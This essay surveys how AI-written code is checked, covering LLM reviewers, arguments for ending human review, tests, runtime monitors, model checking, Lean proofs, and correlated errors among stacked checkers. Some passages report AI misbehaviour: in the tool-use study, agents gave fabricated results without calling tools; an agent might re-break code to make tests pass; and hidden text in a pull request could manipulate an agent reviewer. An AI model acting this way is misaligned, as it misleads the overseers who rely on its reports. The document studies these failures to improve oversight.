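*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by testing six reviewers on short, self-contained functions that are either correct or faulty. If 10% of the functions were faulty, 34.7% of the reviewers' rejections would be of correct code, compared with 12.1% if 30% were faulty. These figures use the researchers' final rulings on which functions were correct. Under the benchmark's audited labels, they rise to 59.2% and 27.3%, so some apparent false alarms come from errors in those labels.

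AI reviewers of chip designs have the same weakness. In *RTLReviewBench*, they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking them to reason before giving a verdict helped more than any other change.

### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that people no longer need to review routine changes. He lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge, and keeping a team aware of changes. He thinks agents can now serve all four more cheaply than people can.

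Monperrus calls the common practice of having people review agents' code a dead end. People approve plausible code without examining it closely, so their approval gives little assurance. The review queue also grows as agents write more code, and developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. As agents improve, there are fewer bugs for reviewers to catch, but their time costs the same. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code that needs a named person to answer for it.

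His criticism of human review is well supported. People approve dangerous commands when asked too often, and *Lights-off?* found that people were worse than agents at catching severe bugs. The volume of code to review has also grown. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over the past year at Meta, the average change grew by 106% in lines of code and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer.

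The evidence that agents can take over code review is weaker. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, where the best agents now resolve more than 80% of tasks, but the benchmark measures how well agents fix faults rather than how well they notice them. Project maintainers would also have rejected many of the passing fixes that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked them to review. On the tests that do measure review, even Claude Opus 5 missed more than a third of the bugs that surfaced after the code was merged.

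Monperrus also describes agent reviews as deterministic. But in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, LLM reviewers gave a second opinion on 167 correct functions they had rejected, and accepted 28. Monperrus concedes that text hidden in a pull request could manipulate an agent reviewer, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

### What agent review leaves out

Some objections to AI review would stand even if agents found every ordinary bug. Osmani argues that a model reviews the code it is given and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down. When a person writes code, a colleague can ask them what it is for. An agent's reasoning is usually lost once the change is made, and it covers how to do the task rather than whether the task was a good idea.

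One answer is to write down the intention first. Aviator, a company that sells software for developers, describes in *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong* a team that spent two days writing and reviewing a specification. An agent then produced about 6,000 lines of code, and a second agent checked them against the specification's 65 criteria in six minutes. Sixty passed, four failed and one passed in part. The team's earlier review of the specification caught problems that would have required a complete rewrite later. Crosley's *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* likewise agrees with Monperrus that agents can take over the line-by-line search for defects, but does not accept that review itself has become unnecessary. A specification still protects only against problems its writers thought of, so the faulty query would have passed if none of the 65 criteria had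 mentioned unshipped orders.

Human reviewers also catch design faults that agents miss. *Lights-off?* found people markedly better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Cloudflare says its AI reviewers often lack information about why engineers designed a system in a certain way, and can't confirm that every program depending on a changed interface has been updated. Monperrus replies that such questions belong in design documents and separate architecture reviews. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, also suspects that teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. Settling design questions outside code review works for large decisions but less well for small ones, such as duplicating a function that the project already has, because the duplicate would appear only in the code.

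People also learn how their software works by reviewing changes to it. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and forum threads about review, in which many developers worry about "comprehension debt", the build-up of code that nobody on the team understands. They also worry that people who review less carefully learn less about the code and so become worse at reviewing it. This feedback loop is still a hypothesis, because the study collected opinions and did not measure whether teams lose their skills. It would matter far more for a system that a team has to maintain for ten years than for a prototype. Kerner reports that only 26% of respondents to the LeadDev survey were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations of each change, though these would help only if people read them.

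The objection Aviator's readers supported most was that an agent can't be held accountable. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* makes a similar point about the merge button, which originally stayed disabled until another developer had approved the change. But a person who approves code without reading it is accountable only in name. A company could instead hold the developer who assigned the task responsible for the result, whether a person or an AI reviewed it. Accountability is therefore a better reason to name a person for every change than to make that person read every line.

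In practice, the two sides disagree less than Monperrus's title suggests. *Lights-off?* would let agents make narrow, low-stakes changes without human review, and Monperrus would keep people reviewing the risky ones. Anthropic's Claude Code team already bases its human approval requirements on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). But it is hard to tell which changes are risky. Cloudflare's system judges by size and file name, which takes little computation and is easy to automate. Those rules would have given the shop's rewritten query the lightest review if it had arrived in its own pull request of ten lines or fewer.

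## Tests, static analysis and proof checkers

An AI reviewer can reject a function and then accept it when asked again. Tests, static analysis and proof checkers apply a fixed procedure, so the same code and inputs nearly always get the same verdict, and a persuasive comment in the code makes no difference. But each procedure checks only a narrow property, which someone has to choose. The online shop's rewritten query, which leaves out orders that have not shipped, could pass all of these checks.

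| Check | What a pass establishes | When it would catch the missing orders |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Every value is of the kind the code expects | Never, because the result is a list of orders either way |
| Static analyser | The code contains none of the patterns its rules describe | Only with a rule written for this case |
| Test suite | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | If a test includes an unshipped order |
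| Runtime rule | The run stayed within set limits | If the limit on lost rows is tight enough |
| Proof checker | The code meets its written specification | If the specification covers unshipped orders |

### Checks that don't run the code

A type checker reads code and confirms that it never, for example, adds a date to a price. In a language with strict types, a pass rules out a whole class of crashes on every possible input, even those nobody thought to test. Developers can extend this protection by defining more specific types. If the shop gave the addresses of its live database and its test copy different types, the type checker would reject a migration script that used the wrong one. Whoever wrote the code that loads the settings file would still have to label each address correctly.

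Static analysis searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a static analyser that looks for code that hides its failures. A typical example is a function that tries to save data, catches the error when saving fails, and reports success anyway. Ordinary tests often miss this because they never make the save fail.

Parris ran the analyser on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 human-written files matched by language and size. It reported 0.435 high-severity findings per file in the agents' code and 0.242 in the human code. These findings are unconfirmed pattern matches, and hiding an error is sometimes the right design. Parris also designed the rules to detect a fault already suspected of being common in AI-written code. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that agents' code differs in style than that it contains more bugs.

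The analyser also disagreed with a language model. It failed two files on seven and eight of its 15 checks, while a model given the same checks passed both files on all of them. Parris concludes that the model overlooked the problems. But some of the analyser's findings may have been false alarms, and the study includes no independent check of which verdicts were right. Parris does not treat a pass from the analyser as evidence that code is safe, and leaves two of the 15 checks entirely to people.

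### How good AI-written tests are

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected result. The agent's test at the online shop used three shipped orders, so both the old query and the faulty one pass it.

Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker*, measured how often tests pass on both the old and the new code. Leith took tests that developers or agents had added with a code change, undid the change, and reran each test, which should then fail if it is useful. Leith also planted small faults, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counted how many the tests caught.

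The AI-written tests came from Extractor, a reverse-engineering tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked for them. The human-written tests came from Django, a framework for building websites, and Pandas, a data analysis library.

| | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | Pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
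| Tests that fail when the change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Planted faults caught, in lines the change touched | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults caught, in any code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

The first row is the easiest to interpret. At 95% confidence, Claude's rate is at most 3.3 percentage points below Django's and at most 1.4 points below Pandas's. The other two rows are useful mainly for comparison, because nobody has established what share of planted faults a good test should catch.

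Most of the tests that still passed after the change was undone had the same weakness as the shop's test. In one case, Claude had replaced a broad rule for recognising a data structure with a more precise one, but the example in its test satisfied both rules.

These results are much better than those of earlier studies, which mostly tested models from before late 2025. One earlier study cited by Leith found that fewer than half of the expected results models wrote into their tests were correct, often because the models had copied what the code did instead of what it should do. However, Leith's main evidence comes from a single project. Django and Pandas are unusually well tested, so matching them is a demanding standard.

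*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) shows that a model can write a test for a known bug, which helps to stop the bug from returning. AI-written tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, and human-written tests detected 17.2%. But as Leith points out, the model had the bug report and the fix, whereas the human tests already existed. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about who would have found the bugs first.

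### Tests that confirm a fault

Leith's three measurements show how well a test detects changes from the code's current behaviour, but not whether that behaviour is correct. If Claude introduced a bug and wrote a test that expected the buggy result, undoing the change would make the test fail, and Leith's method would count the test as effective.

This matters most when a model writes a test by reading code that is already wrong. The Python below is a simplified version of the shop's faulty query, with two tests.

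```python
def order_history(orders):
    return [o["id"] for o in orders if o["shipped"]]

orders = [{"id": 1, "shipped": True},
          {"id": 2, "shipped": False}]

# Written by reading the function
def test_leaves_out_unshipped_orders():
    assert order_history(orders) == [1]

# Written from the request: show customers all their orders
def test_shows_every_order():
    assert order_history(orders) == [1, 2]
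```

The first test passes because it treats the missing order as correct, and its name makes the fault look like a feature. The second test fails and exposes the fault. If a developer later repairs the function, the first test will fail, and an agent told to make all the tests pass might put the fault back.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) compared the tests that models wrote from correct code with those they wrote from faulty code. With GPT-4 Turbo, the share of correct tests fell from 51.5% to 27.3% when the code was faulty, and the share of bugs detected fell from 41.5% to 31.7%. The second drop appears to be from about 17 bugs to 13, judging by the gaps between the percentages, so its size is uncertain. GPT-3.5 detected 24.4% of bugs in both cases, perhaps because only about 16% of its tests were correct even when it worked from correct code.

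Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, hardly changed for GPT-4 Turbo (25.8% and 25.2%). A team that judged its tests by code coverage would have missed the problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that code coverage measured on faulty code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect the fault. Both tests in the example above run every line of the function.

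The models in the 2024 study are old, but the problem comes partly from a lack of information. If the code is the only description of the intended behaviour, even a very capable model may be unable to tell that the code is wrong. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives an example in which writing a docstring, a short description of what the function is for, helped the model write a test that detected the bug, even though the docstring was based on the buggy code. This can work when the code's names and structure make its purpose clear. For the shop, a function called "order history" would be a useful clue, but the original request would be a better one.

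### Passing without finishing the task

Even when people write the tests, code can pass them without being good enough to use. SWE-bench uses tests to decide whether an agent has fixed a bug. Four maintainers of three of its projects reviewed 265 AI-written fixes that had passed. They would have refused to merge roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' own strictness. (They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had in fact merged.)

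Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so current agents that can revise their work should do better. The result is stronger evidence of the tests' limits than of the agents', because the tests did not check much of what the maintainers cared about.

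Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI, tests taken from pull requests may reject a valid solution because the people who wrote them wanted to check one particular change, not every acceptable way of doing the task. For example, a test might require an error message that isn't in the task description.

A weak check can be far more misleading. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A simple check looked for words from a reference text in the agent's answer, and it passed Gemini 2.0 Flash on 63.4% of tasks. A stricter program checked whether the agent had called the right tools with the right details and reported what they returned, and it passed the same model on only 5.6%. In most cases, the model had written a plausible result without running any tool. Gurram attributes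 this largely to the software around the model, which accepted a final answer before carrying out the action that was supposed to produce it.

Both programs were fixed procedures, and they disagreed because one checked a better criterion. Gurram also found that the sequence of tool calls the benchmark stored as correct contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. A program that relied on those sequences would have made the same mistakes on every run.

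### Rules applied while the agent works

A runtime rule checks what happens as a program or agent runs. It can catch faults in the data that are hard to see in the code.

Suppose an agent at the online shop joins a table of 1,000 orders with a table of 1,200 shipments but doesn't specify that the order numbers must match. The database then pairs every order with every shipment and returns 1.2 million rows. The program doesn't crash, and each row contains a real order and a real delivery date, so someone who looked at the first 20 rows might notice nothing wrong. A rule that compares the row counts before and after the join would catch the fault.

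*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) uses such rules to monitor agents that process data. The monitor issues a warning if a step increases the number of rows by 500% or more, removes at least 30% of them, or raises the share of empty values by 20 percentage points. Losing 90% of the rows counts as critical. Khurana argues that a model examining its own output would not flag a faulty join that changes the data this much. That seems too strong, since a model can also count rows, but the rules do so every time without a model call.

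The thresholds determine which faults the monitor misses. If the agent matched orders to shipments by customer instead of by order number, a customer with three orders and three shipments would get nine rows instead of three, an increase of 200%, which is too small to trigger a warning. The shop's faulty query would also pass if only 8% of orders were waiting to ship. Tighter thresholds would catch both faults but also flag many legitimate steps, such as a filter that is supposed to remove a third of the data.

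Khurana's system partly avoids this problem by setting separate requirements for each step. For instance, it can require the output to have as many rows as the input, which would catch both faults. However, a model writes the requirements, and if it misunderstood the task, it could write one that allowed the error.

Gurram tested a different set of runtime rules, which withheld an agent's answer if the agent had made two failed tool calls or the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The rules took a median of seven microseconds per session, compared with 3.6 seconds for the model's work.

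With GPT-4o mini as the agent, they withheld about a third of the answers and reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%, as judged by the simple word-matching check. Withholding as many answers at random would have reduced it to 37.1%. This small advantage disappeared when Gurram used the stricter program to judge the answers. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent had got 100 of the 186 tasks on which the monitor withheld an answer wrong, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Gurram withdrew earlier, more favourable claims about the monitor.

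The rules could not detect a wrong call that ran normally. Gurram changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The tool then returned Manchester's weather. Where the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The rule about failed calls was triggered in 3.2% of sessions with an altered call and 3.5% of the same tasks without one. The agents in this study were mostly older models. Newer ones might notice the wrong city more often, but the rule would still miss the error because no call had failed.

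A rule that compared the city in the call with the city in the user's request would address this fault directly. A similar rule would be harder to write for the shop's migration, because the request didn't name a database.

### Pairing a model's proposals with mechanical checks

Writing precise rules by hand is slow, and most code has none. A language model can instead propose the rules, and other software can test each proposal. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to low-level systems code with a tool called BMC-Agent.

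The tool uses bounded model checking. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, searches for inputs that make the code break a stated rule within a fixed number of steps. If it finds such inputs, it returns them. Otherwise, the code cannot break that rule within the limit. A search limited to 64 passes through a loop would miss a fault that appears only on the 65th.

One of the paper's examples is a function that reads four bytes from memory.

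1. A model reads the function and proposes that it is safe as long as the memory address it receives isn't empty.
2. The solver finds a counterexample, an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it.
3. The tool looks for a place in the program that could pass such an address to the function, and finds none.
4. The model proposes a stricter condition, that at least four bytes must be readable.
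5. The solver confirms that the program's own calls meet this condition and that the function is safe under it, within the chosen limits.

Without the check on the program's own calls in step 5, a model could hide any bug by assuming that the inputs that trigger it never occur. BMC-Agent also treats a successful run as inconclusive if the solver tested no conditions, which guards against checks that silently stop running.

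| What a model proposes | How the tool checks it |
|---|---|
| Conditions that a function needs and results that it guarantees | The solver looks for an execution that breaks them |
| A program that reproduces a suspected fault | The tool compiles and runs it to see whether the fault occurs |
| A stricter condition to remove a false alarm | The solver checks it against the function's known callers, then checks the function again |
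| A judgement on whether the fault could occur in the real system | Fixed rules reject known kinds of false alarm; the model decides the rest |

BMC-Agent, in the last row, still depends heavily on the model's judgement. On a sample of 47 functions, the full tool found 11 confirmed bugs, but it found only one when that judgement was removed. The judgement was also far from perfect. Across 600 functions of an operating system written largely by AI, BMC-Agent reported 43 candidate bugs, and people who read the code confirmed 21. It cost an estimated 15 cents or so per function.

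An earlier tool that used language models without a solver reported 120 candidate bugs in the same system, of which 20 were real. It was less precise than BMC-Agent, but it found six bugs of a kind that BMC-Agent missed entirely, in which a function did not behave as documented. For example, one function reported success after failing to play part of a sound. The solver's standard safety rules did not cover this fault because it neither caused a crash nor corrupted memory.

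BMC-Agent has also found bugs that people had overlooked in widely used software. Its developers proposed 42 fixes to Linux, and the maintainers had merged 14 of them by 23 November 2026.

### When a proof settles every step

A proof checker doesn't need a limit on the number of steps. Lean, the best known, is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a human proof skips obvious steps and builds on centuries of published work, but a Lean proof must include every step. Writing all of this out used to be extremely slow, but agents can now do it.

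The strongest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems and many minor errors in the published arguments, and the new proof resolves them all.

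The proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, is 43.1 million lines long. At one line per second, a person would need about 12,000 hours to read it, or six years of full-time work. The paper reports that Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, has checked every logical step, so nobody has to read the proof to check those steps. It doesn't matter how many agents worked on the proof or how unreliable they were, because the kernel would reject any step that contained a mistake.

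People still have to confirm that the theorem Lean checked is the one they meant. This takes far less work than reading the proof, but the statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, and each has to be defined correctly. If a definition were wrong, Lean could correctly verify a proof of a different theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends tests to run before relying on AI-generated Lean code, such as checking that a proof doesn't contain Lean's marker for a missing step or add its own assumptions. Lean itself has also had a bug that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. Checking one program and a short list of assumptions is still much easier than checking whether 43 million lines are correct.

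A Lean proof doesn't necessarily verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the argument in the company's paper. This doesn't invalidate the Lean proof, but it means the proof isn't evidence that the paper's argument is sound. They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. Some judgements about meaning must therefore be made outside the checker.

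The same method can prove that software meets a specification, but ordinary software rarely has one as settled as a famous theorem. Mathematicians had agreed on how to state the classification decades before the agents began, but the online shop never wrote down what its order history page should show. A model could write the specification. If it worked from the finished query, though, it might specify that the page shows only shipped orders, and the faulty query would then have a valid proof that it meets its specification.

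## What several checks catch together

A change at the online shop might go through an approval gate, a test suite, an AI reviewer and a person before customers see it. The benefit of each extra check depends on the rule for combining the verdicts into one decision and on how often the checks miss the same problems.

### How error rates combine

Let two checkers have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and false alarm rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, and assume for now that their errors are independent. If either checker can block the work, a problem gets through only when both miss it, and a harmless item gets through only when neither flags it. The combined rates are

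$$m = m_1 m_2, \qquad f = 1 - (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2) \approx f_1 + f_2$$

Suppose an action goes ahead only if every check approves it. If the checks miss problems independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, while their combined false alarm rate is roughly the sum of their individual false alarm rates. Monperrus proposes such a rule for code review, in which several review agents must all approve a change.

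Other systems act on a flag only if a second checker confirms it. The slower stage of Anthropic's gate works this way. So does a review prompt in *AACR-Bench* (2026), a code review benchmark, which has a further agent validate each suspected issue. The two effects then swap places:

$$m = 1 - (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2) \approx m_1 + m_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

Three checkers can also vote. The table shows what each rule does if every checker misses 10% of problems and flags 2% of harmless items.

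| Rule | Problems missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 2% |
| Two checkers, either can block | 1% | 4.0% |
| Two checkers, both must agree | 19% | 0.04% |
| Three checkers, any can block | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Three checkers, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Letting either checker block an action makes sense for a deletion that nobody can undo, where a needless block delays the work by a few minutes. Requiring both checkers to agree makes more sense for alerts that people have to read, because false alarms can make them miss the real ones.

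### When the misses overlap

Real checkers rarely err independently. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of problems, and half of those misses are problems that neither can recognise. These 5% always get past both. The rest of each checker's misses fall at random, so they coincide on about 0.05 × 0.05 of all problems. Together the two checkers miss

$$0.05 + 0.05^2 = 5.25\%$$

which is about five times the 1% that independence would give. (The exact figure is 5.26%, because the random misses can fall only on the other 95% of problems.)

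Adding a third checker with the same blind spot lowers the miss rate only to 5.01%. Out of 1,000 problems, one such checker misses 100, two together miss about 53, and three together miss about 50. If their errors were independent, they would miss 100, 10 and 1.

The third checker may still add many false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each checker wrongly flags its own random 2% of harmless actions, then over a million actions the third checker stops two or three more harmful ones and blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones. A much weaker checker would be a better third choice if its misses were independent of the other two checkers' misses. One that missed half of all problems would cut the share that gets past every checker from 5.25% to about 2.6%.

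What a second checker adds therefore depends on its recall among the problems that the first one missed, not on its recall overall. If $r_1$ is the first checker's recall and $r_{2|\text{missed}}$ is the second's recall on what the first missed, then together they catch

$$r = r_1 + (1 - r_1)\, r_{2|\text{missed}}$$

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. In the example, the second checker catches 90% of all problems but only about 47% of the ones that matter.

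If either of two checkers can block code or an action, adding the second doesn't undo the first one's catches, though it may add nothing if both catch the same problems. This assumes that nobody checks less carefully because another check exists. Developers who saw ChatGPT's review before writing their own concentrated on the lines it had pointed to, so in practice a second check can also change how the first is done.

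Overlap has a mixed effect when one checker has to confirm the other's flags. The pair in the example would catch about 85% of problems instead of 81%, because they agree more often. But if half of their false alarms also overlap, the combined false alarm rate is 1.01% instead of 0.04%. A confirming model that finds the same harmless things suspicious will confirm most of those false alarms.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

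Anthropic published enough about its experiment with paid testers to work out all four combinations of verdicts on the 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If either could have blocked a command, adding people would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

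If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, bringing the total caught to 90.5%. Chance alone would rarely produce a shortfall this large. The most likely explanation is that the commands that looked harmless to the classifier also looked harmless to people. But this overlap lowered the total by less than one percentage point. People added little mainly because they caught few of the commands overall.

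By the same counts, if a person had needed to confirm each of the classifier's blocks, only 137 would have stood, and recall would have dropped from 89.0% to 13.0%. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the testers didn't know that anything had flagged the command, and a warning would probably make people look harder. In Yan's experiment, participants still approved 46% of the overreach when a model referred doubtful actions to them. At that rate, people would uphold about half of the classifier's correct blocks.

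### Programs written separately that fail together

Engineers encountered correlated errors decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. This was expected to make failures very rare, on the assumption that separate teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

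Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight failed. If the errors had been independent, there would have been about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

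About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases once the computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so they didn't come from one department's teaching.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the mistakes that remain after one check are harder than average for the next one to catch, even when the two checks have nothing else in common. They cautioned that their result came from a single small program, and that it showed N-version programming to be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not useless.

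*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, each writing the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two of these 48 failed, compared with 115 expected. Shape of Code breaks the figure down by language and finds at least 424 shared failures in each, so nearly all of the 429 inputs must have caused failures in all three languages. Changing the language made almost no difference to which inputs caused failures. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

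Voting still helped considerably, even though the programs' errors were correlated. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. If the errors had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

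*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company agreed more, but the size of the effect differed between the two leaderboards. On the smaller one, sharing a company added about two percentage points to agreement, while making either model more accurate by one standard deviation added more than five. On the larger one, sharing a company added nearly seven points, and the same increase in accuracy added between one and two. Some pairs agreed for no apparent reason. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong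 answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail. The shared-miss calculation depends on how often they fail on the same questions, so the percentages can't be used in it directly. The difference matters in code review because two reviewers that both overlook a bug have automatically made the same mistake, whereas two models that both fail a question with several wrong answers may choose different ones.

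Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that comes closer. For yes-or-no verdicts it reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that their accuracy alone would produce. Independent models score 0, and models that are right and wrong on exactly the same cases score 1.

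The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. For instance, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

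If the trend has continued, today's strongest models share more blind spots than those of 2024 did. But both papers tested older models on exam questions, and finding bugs in a codebase is a different task.

### What a second AI reviewer adds

Two studies from late 2026 tested pairs of reviewers directly. In one, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, 55 of which were wrong despite passing the original benchmark's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 29 of the wrong changes at medium effort, and the much cheaper Haiku 5.5 rejected 27 at high effort. Both rejected 22 of the same changes, so together they caught 34 and missed 21, or 38%. Two reviewers with the same rejection rates but independent errors would have missed 24%.

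Haiku's review added five catches for about 8% of what Opus's review cost, but it also wrongly rejected four of the 35 correct changes, twice as many as Opus did. When the researchers repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed, so running Opus again would probably have added even fewer catches.

The overlap may partly reflect good judgement. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, in which case both models could reasonably have approved. The researchers also found that, across all the models and effort settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that passed a wrong change had described the tested defect, so those approvals weren't oversights. In those cases a second reviewer adds little, and the team would do better to decide which defects should block a merge.

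*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers from different companies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors. Adding another fresh session brought the total to 64, while adding a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, which weakens the case for mixing companies. On the 29 pieces where every review ran successfully, they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped the mixed pair mostly because it was the better reviewer. The fresh Claude sessions also varied widely, finding from 29 to 56 errors, so the size of the gap depends on which sessions are compared. A lightweight outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored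 no better than a same-model review.

The table puts these pairs beside Anthropic's testers. If errors were independent, the two middle columns would match.

| First checker, then second | Second's recall on what the first caught | Second's recall on what the first missed | Recall, first alone and both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier, then people | 14.6% | 5.2% | 89.0%, 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, then Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76% | 19% | 53%, 62% |
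| Claude Opus 4.6, then GPT-5.4 | 63% | 31% | 37%, 57% |

In every pair, the second checker did much worse on the problems that mattered. On the measure Goel and colleagues use, the pair of Claude models scores 0.56, and the pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 scores 0.31. This fits the idea that models from different companies overlap less, but the studies used different errors and reviewers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

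*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about all such comparisons. When a Codex reviewer and a Claude reviewer read the same code, each found problems that the other missed. But they had different permissions and budgets, and nobody had measured how much one model's findings change between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, two runs of a single design scored 15 and 20 out of 24, so some of the apparent difference between the companies' models may be ordinary variation.

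Models from different companies can also make the same specific mistake. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes a file that correctly named Java 21 as the current version with long-term support. Codex and Claude each told the author to change it to Java 25. The paper calls this an invention, but Java 25 was released with long-term support in September 2025, so the models may have judged an old file by newer information. Either way, their agreement would have made the bad advice look more trustworthy.

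### Models that review their own work

A model that checks its own output might fail because it lacks the knowledge to see a fault, or because it sees the fault and excuses it.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, without a specification, a reviewer from the same model family as the writer consolidates the writer's errors instead of reducing them. The two have much the same training, and the reviewer can compare the code only with itself.

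Models seem able to catch some of the faults in their own code. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 AI-written programs that a solver had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security faults. The models flagged 70 of the 89. They knew enough to recognise most of these faults but had not used that knowledge while writing the code. However, the question pointed them towards security, and a reviewer that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would review ordinary changes. OpenAI found that its reviewer lost recall faster on Codex-written code, which suggests that some blind spots carry over from writing to review.

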